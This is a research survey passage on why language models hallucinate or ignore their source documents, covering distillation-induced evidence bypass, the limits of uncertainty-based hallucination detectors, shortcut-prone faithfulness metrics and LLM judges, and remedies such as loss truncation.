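Newer models still show signs of both biases. In *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs*, Cheng, Li and colleagues again used random premises to measure attestation bias, and had to train models specifically to reduce it. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (October 2026) masked the names in 2,554 claims that models had to judge true or false from memory. Overall accuracy changed by only about 3 points, but two models shifted strongly towards answering "false". Names evidently still help models recall facts, although masking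 also removes information, and the test had no premises.

*LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (Cheng, Wang and Steedman, 2025) tested the frequency bias in four open models. Llama 3 8B scored 74.0 out of 100 on inferences that fitted the frequency pattern and 61.7 on those that went against it. Fine-tuning on inference examples raised the first score by 11.2 points, to 85.2, but the second by only 0.8, to 62.5.

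### Better answers, less use of the document

Distillation can have a similar effect on how models use documents. In on-policy distillation, a small student model writes its own answer and learns to imitate a larger teacher's next-token probabilities at every step. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, applied this to Qwen3-4B, which answered questions about scientific papers. For each test question, they made a second version of the paper with one crucial fact changed. They also updated any other passages that depended on this fact and checked that the new version supported only the new answer, which avoids much of the incoherence of simple entity substitution.

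They call it evidence bypass when a model answers correctly from the original paper and then gives the same answer for the altered one.

| Qwen3-4B on the QASPER questions | Before distillation | After distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on original papers | 49.0% | 52.4% |
| Correct on altered papers | 44.5% | 39.2% |
| Evidence bypass | 20.1% | 35.8% |
| Correctly declined to answer when the evidence was missing | 22.0% | 14.4% |

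An ordinary test would have shown only the improvement in the first row. Each bypass rate counts only the questions that the model got right on the original papers, so the rates cover slightly different questions. But the accuracy figures cover the same questions, and they also moved in opposite directions. The same happened on a second dataset and with a smaller student model.

Distillation increased bypass more where the student already strongly favoured the original answer. Xu and colleagues measured this preference before distillation, without giving the student the paper. Bypass rose from about 12 to 17 percent where the preference was weakest, and from about 29 to 49 percent where it was strongest.

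Xu and colleagues point out that when each training question comes with only one document, a student that reads the document and one that ignores it can give identical answers, so training can't favour the first. They therefore trained another student on pairs of papers that supported different answers to the same question. This student kept most of the accuracy gain, with 51.9 percent correct on the original papers, and bypass fell to 25.9 percent, still higher than before distillation.

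## Confident errors and the limits of automatic detection

Xu and colleagues could detect evidence bypass because they had an altered copy of every paper. Users have only one copy, so they need another way to tell when an answer does not come from it. If a model's uncertainty is higher for words it makes up, a program could flag those words automatically. Research on summaries supports this idea, but research on learned associations suggests that models often make the resulting errors with high confidence.

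### Uncertainty at the start of a hallucination

The usual measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the model's prediction for the next token:

H = −Σ p(y | x, prefix) × log p(y | x, prefix)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally probable.

In *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022) calculated the entropy at each token of the 500 XSum references in which Maynez and colleagues' annotators had marked unsupported passages. BART's entropy averaged 3.115 at the first token of an unsupported passage and 2.390 at supported tokens. With natural logarithms, these averages are equivalent to choosing among about 23 and 11 equally likely tokens. For the rest of the unsupported passage, the average was 2.449, close to that for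 supported tokens.

An appendix table in the paper lists these figures under the other summariser tested, a transformer without pretraining. The main text is probably right, because a model's average entropy should be close to its average loss. The average loss on supported tokens was 2.15 for BART and 3.58 for the other model.

Van der Poel and colleagues suggest that a summariser defaults to words that were frequent in training when its next-word prediction is uncertain, and they built a decoding rule on this idea. Their explanation fits the example of the singer from Oslo, where the biography provided weak evidence and the prior determined the output.

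However, journalists wrote these summaries, so the result shows that BART's predictions were uncertain where journalists added outside facts. These may not be the places where BART itself would have generated unsupported facts. An unsupported passage also often begins with a name or a new phrase, where many continuations are possible even in a faithful summary. Comparing the first tokens of unsupported passages with the first tokens of supported names would have been fairer than comparing them with all supported tokens, which include easily predicted words such as "of".

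### Surnames that predict birthplaces

The experiments in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* produced the opposite kind of error, which the model makes confidently. The researchers invented 20,000 people, each with a date of birth, birth city, university, field of study, employer and employer's city. They linked surnames to particular attribute values, much as surnames ending in "-kov" suggest a Russian birthplace. With probability ρ, a person received the value linked to their surname. Otherwise, the researchers picked one at random from all possible values. At ρ = 0 the surname doesn't help predict the attribute, and at ρ = 0.9 it predicts the attribute correctly about nine times in ten.

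The researchers trained small GPT-2-style models on 50 descriptions of each of the first 10,000 people. They then asked the models for the birthplaces of 2,000 of these people and of new people created by changing their middle names. The new people appear nowhere in the training text, so any birthplace a model gives for them counts as a hallucination.

Five detectors had to separate the two groups without access to the correct answers. Perplexity measures how improbable the model's own answer was. Logit entropy measures uncertainty about the next token, and window entropy measures it within a short stretch of text. The attention score summarises patterns in the attention heads. The linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the model's hidden states, the vectors each layer passes to the next.

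The researchers scored detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen hallucination a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correct answer. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Some detectors did well at ρ = 0, but their scores fell as ρ rose, and most had failed by ρ = 0.9. The same happened when the researchers added data about the invented people to the training of SmolLM2, an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters.

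Uncertainty becomes less useful for detecting guesses as ρ rises. Suppose there are 100 possible birth cities. At ρ = 0, the best prediction for an unknown person gives each city a probability of 0.01, with an entropy of 4.6. At ρ = 0.9, the city linked to the surname gets a probability of about 0.9, and the entropy drops to 0.8. The entropy for a well-memorised birthplace is close to zero in both cases, so the difference in entropy between remembering and guessing is much smaller at ρ = 0.9.

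Refusal training was no more successful. The researchers added questions about unknown people to the fine-tuning data, with "I don't know" as the right answer. They tested the models on 5,000 known and 5,000 unknown people whose names followed the same distribution. As ρ rose, the models refused fewer questions about unknown people and correctly answered fewer about known people. Almost all the lost accuracy on known people came from refusals. The decline occurred at every size from 100 million to 1 billion parameters. These models are tiny by current standards, so the results are weak evidence about leading models.

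The detectors in this experiment failed to tell remembered facts from inferences, which is harder than telling answers that are usually right from answers that are usually wrong. At ρ = 0.9, the surname would correctly predict the birthplace of about nine in ten new people drawn in the same way. The confident guess is therefore a good one, and it counts as a hallucination only because the person does not exist.

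### The kernel argument

The researchers also offer a mathematical explanation based on kernel regression, which predicts the value at a new point from the training points, giving the most weight to those nearby. Their training points lie on a sphere and are labeled +1 or −1. In one region 99 percent of the labels are +1, in another 99 percent are −1, and in the rest each label is equally likely to be either. The absolute value of the prediction serves as the model's confidence, and the detector flags any prediction whose confidence is below a fixed threshold, such as 0.5.

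At a new point in the first region, nearly all the neighbours are +1, so the prediction is close to 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 and the detector doesn't flag it. In the random region, the neighbours cancel out, so the prediction is close to zero and the detector flags it. The threshold therefore detects guesses only where there is no pattern to learn.

Changing how the model learns does not remove the problem. Smoothing the predictions also leaves the model with low confidence at training points in the random region, so the detector flags facts from the training data. Giving weight only to extremely close neighbours makes the model confident only at its training points, which makes detection trivial but prevents the model from generalising. The main theorem covers models that memorise every training point and still generalise well, as language models roughly do. With enough data, these models also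 become confident throughout the two regions with a pattern.

This is a convincing argument against using confidence to tell whether a model has seen a particular fact. It is less relevant to finding errors, because 99 percent of the confident predictions in those regions are correct. The link to neural networks also depends on an approximation for extremely wide networks, so the theorem is better read as an analogy for language models than as a proof about them.

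### Testing the idea on GPT-5

In real training text, nobody can set ρ. The researchers therefore used Wikipedia to estimate how strongly the names and terms in a question were associated with those in the model's answer:

overlap = articles that mention both / articles that mention either

If one name appears in 100 articles, another in 50, and 30 articles contain both, the overlap is 30/120, or 0.25. The researchers asked each model every question in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, ten times and took its most common answer to each. They then sorted the questions into five groups by overlap.

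Greater overlap was associated with higher self-reported confidence, on a scale of 1 to 5, and with more agreement among the ten answers. The researchers could use only these two measures for GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3. On the open models GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, they also tried the detectors from the surname experiment. All of them performed worse as overlap rose, and most were barely better than guessing in the group with the most overlap.

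When asked which academic society had elected the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve in 2020, the model answered the Association for Computing Machinery. The right answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The term "computer scientist" had an overlap of 0.0785 with the wrong answer and 0.0099 with the right one.

However, overlap is only a rough substitute for ρ. Wikipedia is a small part of what these models read, and two names often share articles because the fact connecting them is true, so higher confidence in strongly associated answers is partly justified. The groups may also differ in how difficult their questions are or how famous their subjects are. The detectors' poor results in the highest-overlap group are stronger evidence than the rise in confidence, because the right and wrong answers they had to separate in that group had similar overlap.

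Other research confirms that confident errors occur, whatever their cause. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports that models can hallucinate with high certainty even when they have the information to answer correctly, and that the same errors recur in different settings. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that all four main types of detector are worse at finding errors that a model repeats each time it answers, including detectors that do not compare repeated answers.

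### Errors with and without an association

Both findings can be right if they concern different errors. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) distinguish between associated and unassociated hallucinations. A model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" produces an associated hallucination, because it misapplies a real link between Obama and a city where he lived. A model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston and gives her birthplace as Portland produces an unassociated one. Knowledge overshadowing, in which a common fact displaces a rarer one, would normally produce associated hallucinations.

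The researchers asked two open models 12,293 factual questions. To classify an error, they blocked attention to the person or thing the question was about and measured how much the model's prediction changed. They called the error an associated hallucination if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and an unassociated hallucination otherwise. Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

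The model's output had low entropy for correct answers and associated hallucinations, and high entropy for unassociated hallucinations. Since unassociated hallucinations were about five times as common as associated ones, the average entropy of all errors could be high even though many individual errors were confident. This would reconcile the results for BART with those for the surnames, although the model here was answering factual questions, not writing summaries.

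The proportions depend on how well known the subject is. Associated hallucinations made up 1 percent of answers about the least viewed subjects on Wikipedia and 14 percent of answers about the most viewed, where they accounted for nearly three in ten errors. So confident errors are most common on the subjects people probably ask about most.

Hidden states show a similar division. In both correct answers and associated hallucinations, information about the subject reaches the last word of the question, and the hidden state there becomes specific to that subject. By layer 25, the average cosine similarity between hidden states for different questions, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction, had fallen to about 0.2 in both cases. For unassociated hallucinations it was still about 0.5, because those states mostly reflected wording the questions shared. A probe can therefore detect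 whether the model has retrieved something about Obama, but it has much less information about whether Chicago is the correct answer.

Cheang and colleagues tested five signals, each on equal numbers of correct answers and errors of one kind.

| Signal, in Llama 3 8B | AUROC for associated hallucinations | AUROC for unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
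| Attention to the subject's name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The results for Mistral 7B were similar, at 0.46 to 0.63 for associated hallucinations and 0.81 to 0.92 for unassociated ones. Refusal training also worked better on unassociated hallucinations. After training on them, Llama refused 82 percent of new questions of that kind, but also 29.5 percent of the questions it had answered correctly. After training on associated hallucinations, it refused only 33 percent of new questions of that kind.

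Part of this contrast may come from how the researchers sorted the errors. Blocking attention to a name changes confident predictions most, so the method tends to classify confident errors as associated. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that the method guarantees some of the similarity in attention. They also disturbed the hidden states directly, at the name and at the last token, which affected correct answers and associated hallucinations similarly.

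### Detectors and metrics with shortcuts of their own

A detector can also score well by learning a shortcut. Chen and colleagues compared seven detectors of invented objects in image captions with a rule that looks only at an object's position, rating objects later in the caption as more likely to be invented. Across six vision-language models, the rule averaged an AUROC of 0.80, while the best detector reached 0.81.

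Two of the detectors, which add up the model's attention to the image or to its earlier words, seem to depend almost entirely on an object's position in the text. When the researchers deleted the sentences before an object, it scored as less suspicious on both detectors. Replacing those sentences with neutral text unrelated to the image had little effect, so the loss of their content did not explain the change. With LLaVA-1.5-13B, both detectors kept nearly all their accuracy when the researchers swapped the photograph for a blank grey image. Their accuracy fell almost to chance when the model described the smallest objects first.

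Automatic metrics for finished text have similar problems. A reference-free metric scores an output using only the source, so it doesn't reward a summary for repeating unsupported details from a reference summary. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) examines two such metrics for faithfulness, FactCC and DAE, which are neural networks trained to judge whether an article supports a summary. The paper compares them with density, the average length of the passages that a summary copies from the article.

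Copied text is usually faithful, so density, which measures how much a summary copies from its source, is a reasonable clue to faithfulness. But it cannot distinguish a faithful summary from an unfaithful one that copies just as much. "Northfield led until the 88th minute and won 3–2" copies a long phrase from the football report but names the wrong winner. On summaries by 16 systems, FactCC's scores correlated at 0.36 with human ratings and 0.59 with density, while DAE's correlated at 0.38 and 0.76. Density itself matched the human ratings about as well as DAE did, so a metric that followed those ratings closely would have correlated much less with density than DAE did.

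The shortcut matters most when developers compare good systems. The table shows how often each metric picked the more faithful of two systems, first for all pairs and then for pairs in which both systems were faithful and copied little.

| Metric | All pairs | Faithful systems that copy little |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| Metric trained to ignore density | 85.3% | 59.2% |

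Among the better systems, the first three metrics were less accurate than chance. Durmus and colleagues trained the fourth with an added component that predicted density from the metric's internal representation, and penalised the metric when the prediction succeeded. This metric was the most accurate on both sets of pairs, which supports the view that density had skewed the others' scores, though its accuracy of 59.2 percent is still not much better than chance.

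Metrics for chatbot replies can correlate more strongly with other properties of the text than with human ratings. On one dataset, scores from the metric USL-H had a correlation of 0.36 with reply length and 0.32 with human ratings. On another, scores from the metric MAUDE had a correlation of 0.37 with perplexity under GPT-2 and 0.30 with human ratings. GPT-2 calculated that perplexity without the preceding conversation, so it reflects little more than a language prior.

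Length can also distort the evaluation of detectors. Many tests label an answer as a hallucination if its ROUGE score against the correct answer is below 0.3. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that answers of more than 100 tokens always fell below this threshold, even when they were correct. A detector that reacts to length will therefore score well. Eigenscore, which compares the hidden states of several answers, had correlations of 0.83 and 0.89 with answer length in the two models tested. Using the average length of a model's answers as the detector worked about as well. When a language model supplied the labels instead of ROUGE, the AUROC of the perplexity detector fell from 0.852 to 0.584 in the worst case. This is a drop of 31 percent, though the paper reports 45.9 percent because it divides by the lower figure.

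### Language models as judges

Developers now often use a language model as the judge, which can match human judgments more closely than ROUGE does. In the same paper, three people assessed each of 200 answers, and agreement with them was 0.72 for the judge, GPT-4o-mini, and 0.14 for ROUGE. The researchers had deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so the gap would be smaller in an ordinary sample. The judge also had the correct answer for comparison, which makes the task easier than checking a long summary against its source.

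LLM judges that compare two summaries are still sensitive to length and order. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models summarise 200 science articles from the Guardian and asked four judges which of two summaries was better. The judges chose the longer summary about 74 percent of the time, although winners averaged only 13 or 14 words more than losers. When the researchers held every summary to a tenth of its article's length, the figure fell to 57 percent. Longer summaries may be better because they contain more information, so bias may not account for all of the preference.

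The order in which two summaries are shown has no bearing on their quality, but it also affects the judge's choice. After controlling for length, Zarei and colleagues showed each pair in both orders. The judge chose the same position both times, and so contradicted itself, in 24 to 53 percent of cases, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. Random choice would produce 50 percent. The judges usually favoured the summary next to the article, so the first if the article came before the summaries and the second if it came after. The researchers suggest that position determines the choice when the judge detects little difference in quality, much as a prior determines the next word when the evidence is weak. Allowing a verdict of "equal" and asking the judge to consider each criterion separately reduced the contradictions by 44 to 65 percent.

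Judges may also prefer the style of machine-written text. *Blind to the Human Touch* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine small models, with 1 to about 12 billion parameters, as judges of paired summaries. Each pair had one summary by a person and one by a model, both about 100 words long. The judges rarely chose the human summary, and all but the smallest preferred the machine's more strongly when the two had fewer words in common. The researchers did not ask people which summaries were better, so some of this preference may have been deserved.

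*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) included human ratings, and its automatic judges largely agreed with them. Both found the models' summaries polished but less informative than human-written ones. The automatic judges tended to favour the models' summaries only on coherence and conciseness, so a preference for machine-written text does not seem to determine every rating.

Length also appears to matter less when a judge decides whether a single output is grounded in its source. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026), the correlation between a judge's errors and text length was only 0.17, so length accounted for about 3 percent of the variation in errors. When the outputs were divided into four groups by length, the judge's AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.97 in each group.

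A judge of faithfulness has much the same task as the models in McKenna and colleagues' experiment, which tended to accept unsupported statements that they rated as true. A judge that has learned the same association as the summariser might therefore accept "Northfield held on" for the same reason the summariser wrote it. The experiments on judges varied the length, order and authorship of the summaries, but not how plausible the false statements would seem to someone who had not read the source.

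## When relying on a prior is right and when it is a mistake

If the end of the football report were smudged, a reader might sensibly guess that Northfield had won. The summariser wrote the same thing with the result in plain view. The case for calling its error a shortcut has four steps:

1. The output should depend only on the source.
2. The learned association does not determine the right output.
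3. The model uses the association anyway.
4. So the model has learned the wrong rule.

Changing a single name, adjective or pronoun can change what a model writes, which is good evidence that models use such associations. The other steps are more doubtful.

### What the output should depend on

A prior can help resolve errors and ambiguities in a source. If a scanned report reads "Northfie1d", with a digit in place of a letter, the summary should say "Northfield". A translator with no other context should take "spring" in "They met in the spring" to mean the season, although it could mean a pool of water.

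Sometimes the output needs information that the source lacks. A Spanish translation of "The assistant finished the work" has to use a masculine or feminine article, but the English doesn't give the assistant's gender. McMilin (2024), in *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks*, calls a task unspecified if nothing in the input determines the answer. On such a task a model can use only correlations, whereas a model that takes a shortcut fails to use evidence that was available.

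Cao and colleagues argue that true additions to the source, such as Juncker's office, can make a summary easier to understand. How far a model should rely on the source also depends on the task. Sun, Bai and Dredze point out in *Task Matters* (2025) that most research on conflicts between documents and a model's memory uses questions that the model should answer from the document. Other tasks call for the model's own knowledge, either alone or together with the document.

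A narrower version of the first step is easier to defend. When the task is to report what a source says, the output should agree with it on every point the source settles. This covers the winner of the match and the singer's birthplace, but not the assistant's gender.

### Which associations are spurious

A late lead does not determine who wins, but almost no single cue determines anything by itself. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, accept the consequence that all such correlations are spurious. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single word gives any information about the answer. With two possible answers, this means that

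p(answer | word) = 1/2 for every word

"Amazing" usually signals a favourable film review, but it can also follow "not" or be sarcastic. A system that relies on the word alone has learned how reviewers tend to use it but not how sentences express opinions. Gardner and colleagues concede that relying on the word is useful for sorting reviews, but they are concerned with testing whether a machine understands language.

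Real data rarely meet this standard. Suppose that people writing example reviews discard a fraction r of the negative ones containing "amazing". The share of positive reviews among those with the word then rises from one half to 1/(2 − r), or 52.6 percent if r is 0.1. With 100 such reviews, the difference would be indistinguishable from chance, but with 10,000 it would be more than five standard errors. Collecting more data in the same way makes the bias easier to detect but does not reduce it.

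Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that this definition groups very different associations together. If reviewers happen to like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" in "the pizza was amazing" predict a favourable review. But replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the opinion unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. The association with "pizza" would also fail among people who dislike pizza, whereas it is hard to imagine reviewers using "amazing" as a criticism.

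A word can also affect the opinion a review expresses without predicting that opinion by itself. If negation were perfectly balanced, "delicious" would be as common in bad reviews ("wasn't delicious") as in good ones, yet replacing it with "disappointing" would still reverse the opinion. Eisenstein uses a small artificial grammar to show that every part of the sentence is uninformative only under this perfect balance, which real language almost never has. Counting words can therefore suggest which associations are spurious, but confirming this requires knowledge of the task.

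*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) similarly distinguishes irrelevant features from necessary ones. A director's name is irrelevant to whether a review is favourable, so a model should ignore it. The word "not" is often necessary but never enough, so relying on it alone is a mistake.

In the biographies with swapped names, the name was irrelevant to the person's nationality because the text stated it. "Hot" is harder to classify because it wrongly suggested water in the sentence about John's wife, but is good evidence for that meaning in "They bathed in the hot spring." The second step therefore has to concern a particular source. An association misleads when the rest of that source establishes a different answer.

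### What complete balancing would remove

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that treating every single-word correlation as spurious, and balancing the training data until none remains, would remove either too little or too much. They illustrate "too little" with four two-word reviews: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, but a model can still memorise the two-word phrases. It will then misjudge "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good".

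Balancing the phrases as well would mean labelling "very good" negative as often as positive, which would leave nothing to learn. In general, if a dataset is balanced for every combination of words up to the length of its longest text, its texts contain no information about their labels.

An experiment in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (Serrano, Dodge and Smith, 2023) supports the first half of this argument. It used SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs for which a model must judge whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. "Nobody" appears in 2,368 contradictions and only 13 other pairs. The researchers gave some examples more weight in training so that each of 3,866 words would predict the three answers more evenly. The average imbalance for single words fell from 0.057 to 0.040, but for a sample of 200 word pairs it rose from 0.059 to 0.122.

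Models trained on the reweighted data were still more accurate on examples where a word appeared with its usual answer. Small networks without any pretraining showed the same pattern, so pretraining cannot be the whole explanation. Reweighting does not add new examples, so the unusual cases still have little variety. Writing new examples of these cases might work better.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that complete balance is desirable. A model asked who the US president is should name the current one by default. The answer changes to Donald Trump if the question is about 2019, and to Josiah Bartlet if it is about the first season of *The West Wing*. Readers need such defaults because language leaves so much unsaid, and balancing them away would remove useful knowledge.

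They consider the reply that balancing might remove the general link between the office and a name but keep the link for a given year, and they answer that the year often goes unstated. A stronger reply for text generators is that balancing need not remove a model's defaults altogether. The paired photographs in VQA v2.0 make the question alone less informative, but the picture still determines the answer. A model trained this way could keep its defaults for questions without a picture, provided it learned them elsewhere.

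Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that partial balancing can help. They also make an exception for social stereotypes, which they do not want models to use as defaults.

### A reader with a prior

A model that follows an association against the source may not have learned the wrong rule. A careful reader also starts from what is usual and revises it based on the text. In the example of the singer, the prior odds were 30 to 1 in favour of London over Oslo. Suppose biographies give the wrong birthplace for one in 1,000 London-born singers and, in the worst case, the wrong birthplace is always Oslo. The word "Oslo" in a biography then favours Oslo over London by about 1,000 to 1, so the reader should conclude that Oslo is about 33 times as likely as London.

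The model treated the same word as evidence of only 20 to 1. That would be reasonable if biographies gave Oslo as the birthplace of one in 20 singers born in London. The model's prior was sound, and so was the way it combined the prior with the evidence, but it underestimated the strength of the evidence. There is even less reason for a summariser to rely on its prior, because it only has to report what the biography says, and the text is nearly conclusive about that.

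*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) makes this argument for tasks with a single right answer, such as decoding a message in which every letter has been shifted 13 places. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the evidence, as in the singer example. Only one message fits the code, so the evidence should rule out all the others, whatever the prior. But a model estimates the evidence imperfectly, so several candidates remain, and the prior favours the most ordinary one. GPT-4 reversed lists of words correctly 97 percent of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 53 percent when it was an improbable one. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, showed the same weakness in *When a Language Model Is Optimized for Reasoning, Does It Still Show Embers of Autoregression?* (2024). Its decoding accuracy ranged from 47 percent for the least probable messages to 92 percent for the most probable.

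Documents seem to produce a similar effect. *Harnessing the Unseen* (2025) reports that models relied more on memory, and less on a conflicting passage, as the context grew longer. Extra text does not make a passage less credible, so the models probably relied on it less because they lost track of it, not because it was implausible.

Newer models can apply Bayes' rule well when they reason before answering. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave open models the prior probabilities of eight invented protein classes and the exact probability of every experimental result. Without reasoning, the more recent models often identified the most likely class but gave it too much or too little probability. With reasoning, their answers were almost exact, except in a harder version that required simulation. Because the models were calculating with stated numbers, the experiment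 does not show whether a model gives a word in a biography the right weight when it predicts the next word.

Models can also give the prior too little weight. In an example from *AutoDiscovery* (2025), a model with a strong prior belief was given new experimental evidence and put the probability of a hypothesis at 0.51, as if it had no prior. Formally combining the prior with the evidence gave 0.74. *BASIL* (2025) notes that people also give priors too much or too little weight, but cites research in which language models strayed further from Bayes' rule than people did.

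A model that gives too little weight to the evidence in its source still fails when the source contains something unusual, so in practice it behaves much like a model that has learned a shortcut. But it needs a different fix. It has to make better use of the source, and weakening its prior could make it worse when the source lacks the relevant information.

### Changing the decisive part

A practical test is to change only the part of the source that determines the correct output, and see whether the output changes to match. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls this a sensitivity test. An invariance test instead changes something that should not affect the output.

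A sensitivity test changes one detail of the input and checks whether the output changes as it should. In the football report, "scored twice to win 3–2" could become "scored once to draw 2–2". A summariser that writes "Northfield held on" for both versions is not using the result. Changing "88th" to "80th" should not change the winner named in the summary. The translations of "he" and "she" sentences and the scientific papers with one altered fact were also sensitivity tests.

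A set of tests needs some edits that change the right answer and some that don't. Gardner and colleagues calculate, under strong assumptions, that edits to a biased dataset remove its single-word cues only if they change the right answer about half the time. The cues remained in a set of film reviews where every edit reversed the verdict, but most disappeared from a set of yes-or-no questions where somewhat less than half of the edits changed the answer.

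A failure can have other causes. Joshi and colleagues tested whether the language model RoBERTa-large assumes that one sentence follows from another when the two share most of their words. On sentence pairs for which this assumption is wrong, the model answered correctly 56.2 percent of the time in one collection and 93.6 percent in another. The harder collection used constructions that were rare in the model's training data, so unfamiliar grammar may explain part of the difference. The altered source should therefore read as naturally as the original.

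**A misspelt name.** Suppose a report calls a witness "Annathon" and the summary calls her "Annabeth". If changing the report to "Annabeth" leaves the summary the same, the model is not using the spelling. But a summariser that correctly changes "Jonh" to "John" would also give the same summary for both spellings. The rest of the document can help distinguish a correction from a mistake. If "John" appears five times and "Jonh" once, "Jonh" is a typo. If every mention reads "Annathon", the model has no grounds for changing it. GPT-4 did turn "Annathon" into "Annabeth" when decoding a message written in a shift cipher, which was clearly a mistake because the cipher determined every letter.

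"The assistant finished the work" leaves the assistant's gender open, so it contains no gender cue to change. Adding one, as in "The assistant said that she had finished the work", should make the translation feminine. An invariance test can still use the original sentence by changing details that are irrelevant to gender. McMilin ran such a test in English on models from BERT to GPT-3.5, with sentences such as "In 1953, ___ was a teenager". The probabilities of "he" and "she" varied with the date and place, and larger models did little better.

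A translator that always chose the masculine would pass this invariance test, so passing does not show that the default is good. The source text does not determine whether to use the masculine, give both forms or ask the user. Schwartz and Stanovsky recommend that models abstain or ask when the context is insufficient.

If a document clearly but falsely states that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, a summary of it should say Rome, and if the document is changed to say Lyon, so should the summary. But if the user wants to know where the tower really is, the answer should be Paris in both cases.

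Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 sometimes relied on its prior when it should not have, and sometimes failed to rely on it when it should have. When told to answer only from the passage, it was about 31 percentage points less accurate if the passage made an implausible claim that contradicted its memory than if the passage agreed with it. When told to use only its own knowledge, it was 89.2 percent accurate with a passage that agreed, 71.8 percent with an implausible contradiction and 33.7 percent with a plausible one. The last figure may exaggerate the problem. The plausible passages came from questions with more than one acceptable answer, so the model may sometimes have switched to another correct answer, although it had been told to ignore the passage.

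## Remedies in the training data and the training objective

A good remedy would make a model use its source whenever the source determines the answer, without weakening the priors it needs elsewhere. Developers can try to do this by changing the training examples or the loss.

To show that a remedy has removed a shortcut, researchers need to test it on inputs where the usual association gives the wrong output, such as biographies with swapped names. They have run such tests on adversarial training, preference training and training with altered documents. The evidence for the methods that drop training examples, and for one that compares a translator with a language model, comes from ordinary test sets.

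### Dropping bad references

One remedy for unfaithful references is to delete them, but a strict filter would remove more than three quarters of XSum, and someone would have to check every article-summary pair.

In *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, Kang and Hashimoto (2020) used the model's loss to decide which training examples to drop. They worked with Gigaword, a collection of news articles and headlines. One article reports that Microsoft is unveiling a new operating system, and its headline adds that businesses can get it on Thursday. Of 300 headlines they checked by hand, 35 percent contained facts missing from the article. The loss averaged 34.3 on these headlines and 20.5 on the others. More than 80 percent of the headlines with a loss above 40 contained such facts.

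Loss truncation has three steps:

1. Train the model on all the data in the usual way.
2. Estimate, from the last 10,000 examples, the loss that only a fraction c of examples exceed.
3. Continue training, but skip every example above that threshold.

The first step is necessary because early losses are a poor indicator of which references are bad. The model can also learn to write fluently from references that it later skips.

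Kang and Hashimoto justify the method with a bound on the total variation distance (TV), which is 0 if nobody could tell the model's outputs from human ones and 1 if an ideal judge always could:

TV² ≤ ½ × KL + 2c + c²

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the remaining data and the model. Ordinary log loss has no upper limit, so a few strange references can influence a model heavily, and dropping a small fraction of the data can give a much tighter guarantee. But in the main experiment c was 0.6, which makes the last two terms add up to 1.56. Since TV cannot exceed 1, the bound provides no guarantee at this setting. This setting also means that at least two in five of the dropped headlines were probably faithful, since only about 35 percent of all headlines added facts.

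Crowd workers rated how much of each headline's information was in the article. The truncated model scored 3.79, the human headlines 3.63, and an ordinary model with beam search, which keeps several candidate outputs and picks the most probable, 3.51. The truncated model also used a new decoding step, which generated many headlines and chose one from the tenth with the lowest loss, so the ratings do not separate the effect of the training from that of the decoding step. The decoding step also cut the diversity score from 0.88 to 0.12.

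A faithful reference with unusual content may also have a high loss. In the singer example, the loss on the correct birthplace is much higher in an Oslo biography than in a London one. Loss truncation would therefore tend to skip the Oslo biographies, which are the ones that teach the model to override its prior. Tests on ordinary Gigaword headlines cannot show whether this happens.

### Pruning examples that look alike

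In *KSHSeek*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) remove correct examples that resemble text on a different subject. They studied errors such as several chatbots' claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. In software versions and book sections, 9.11 does come after 9.9.

The researchers combined four sets of questions, on science, finance, general trivia and basketball. For every example in one set, their program finds the 50 examples in each of the other sets that share the most vocabulary with it. It then deletes the examples that come up most often or match most closely. This differs from removing duplicates, because the matching examples can have quite different meanings. The program deleted only about 0.5 percent of the finance, trivia and basketball sets, including 74 of the 14,000 trivia questions, and nothing from the science set.

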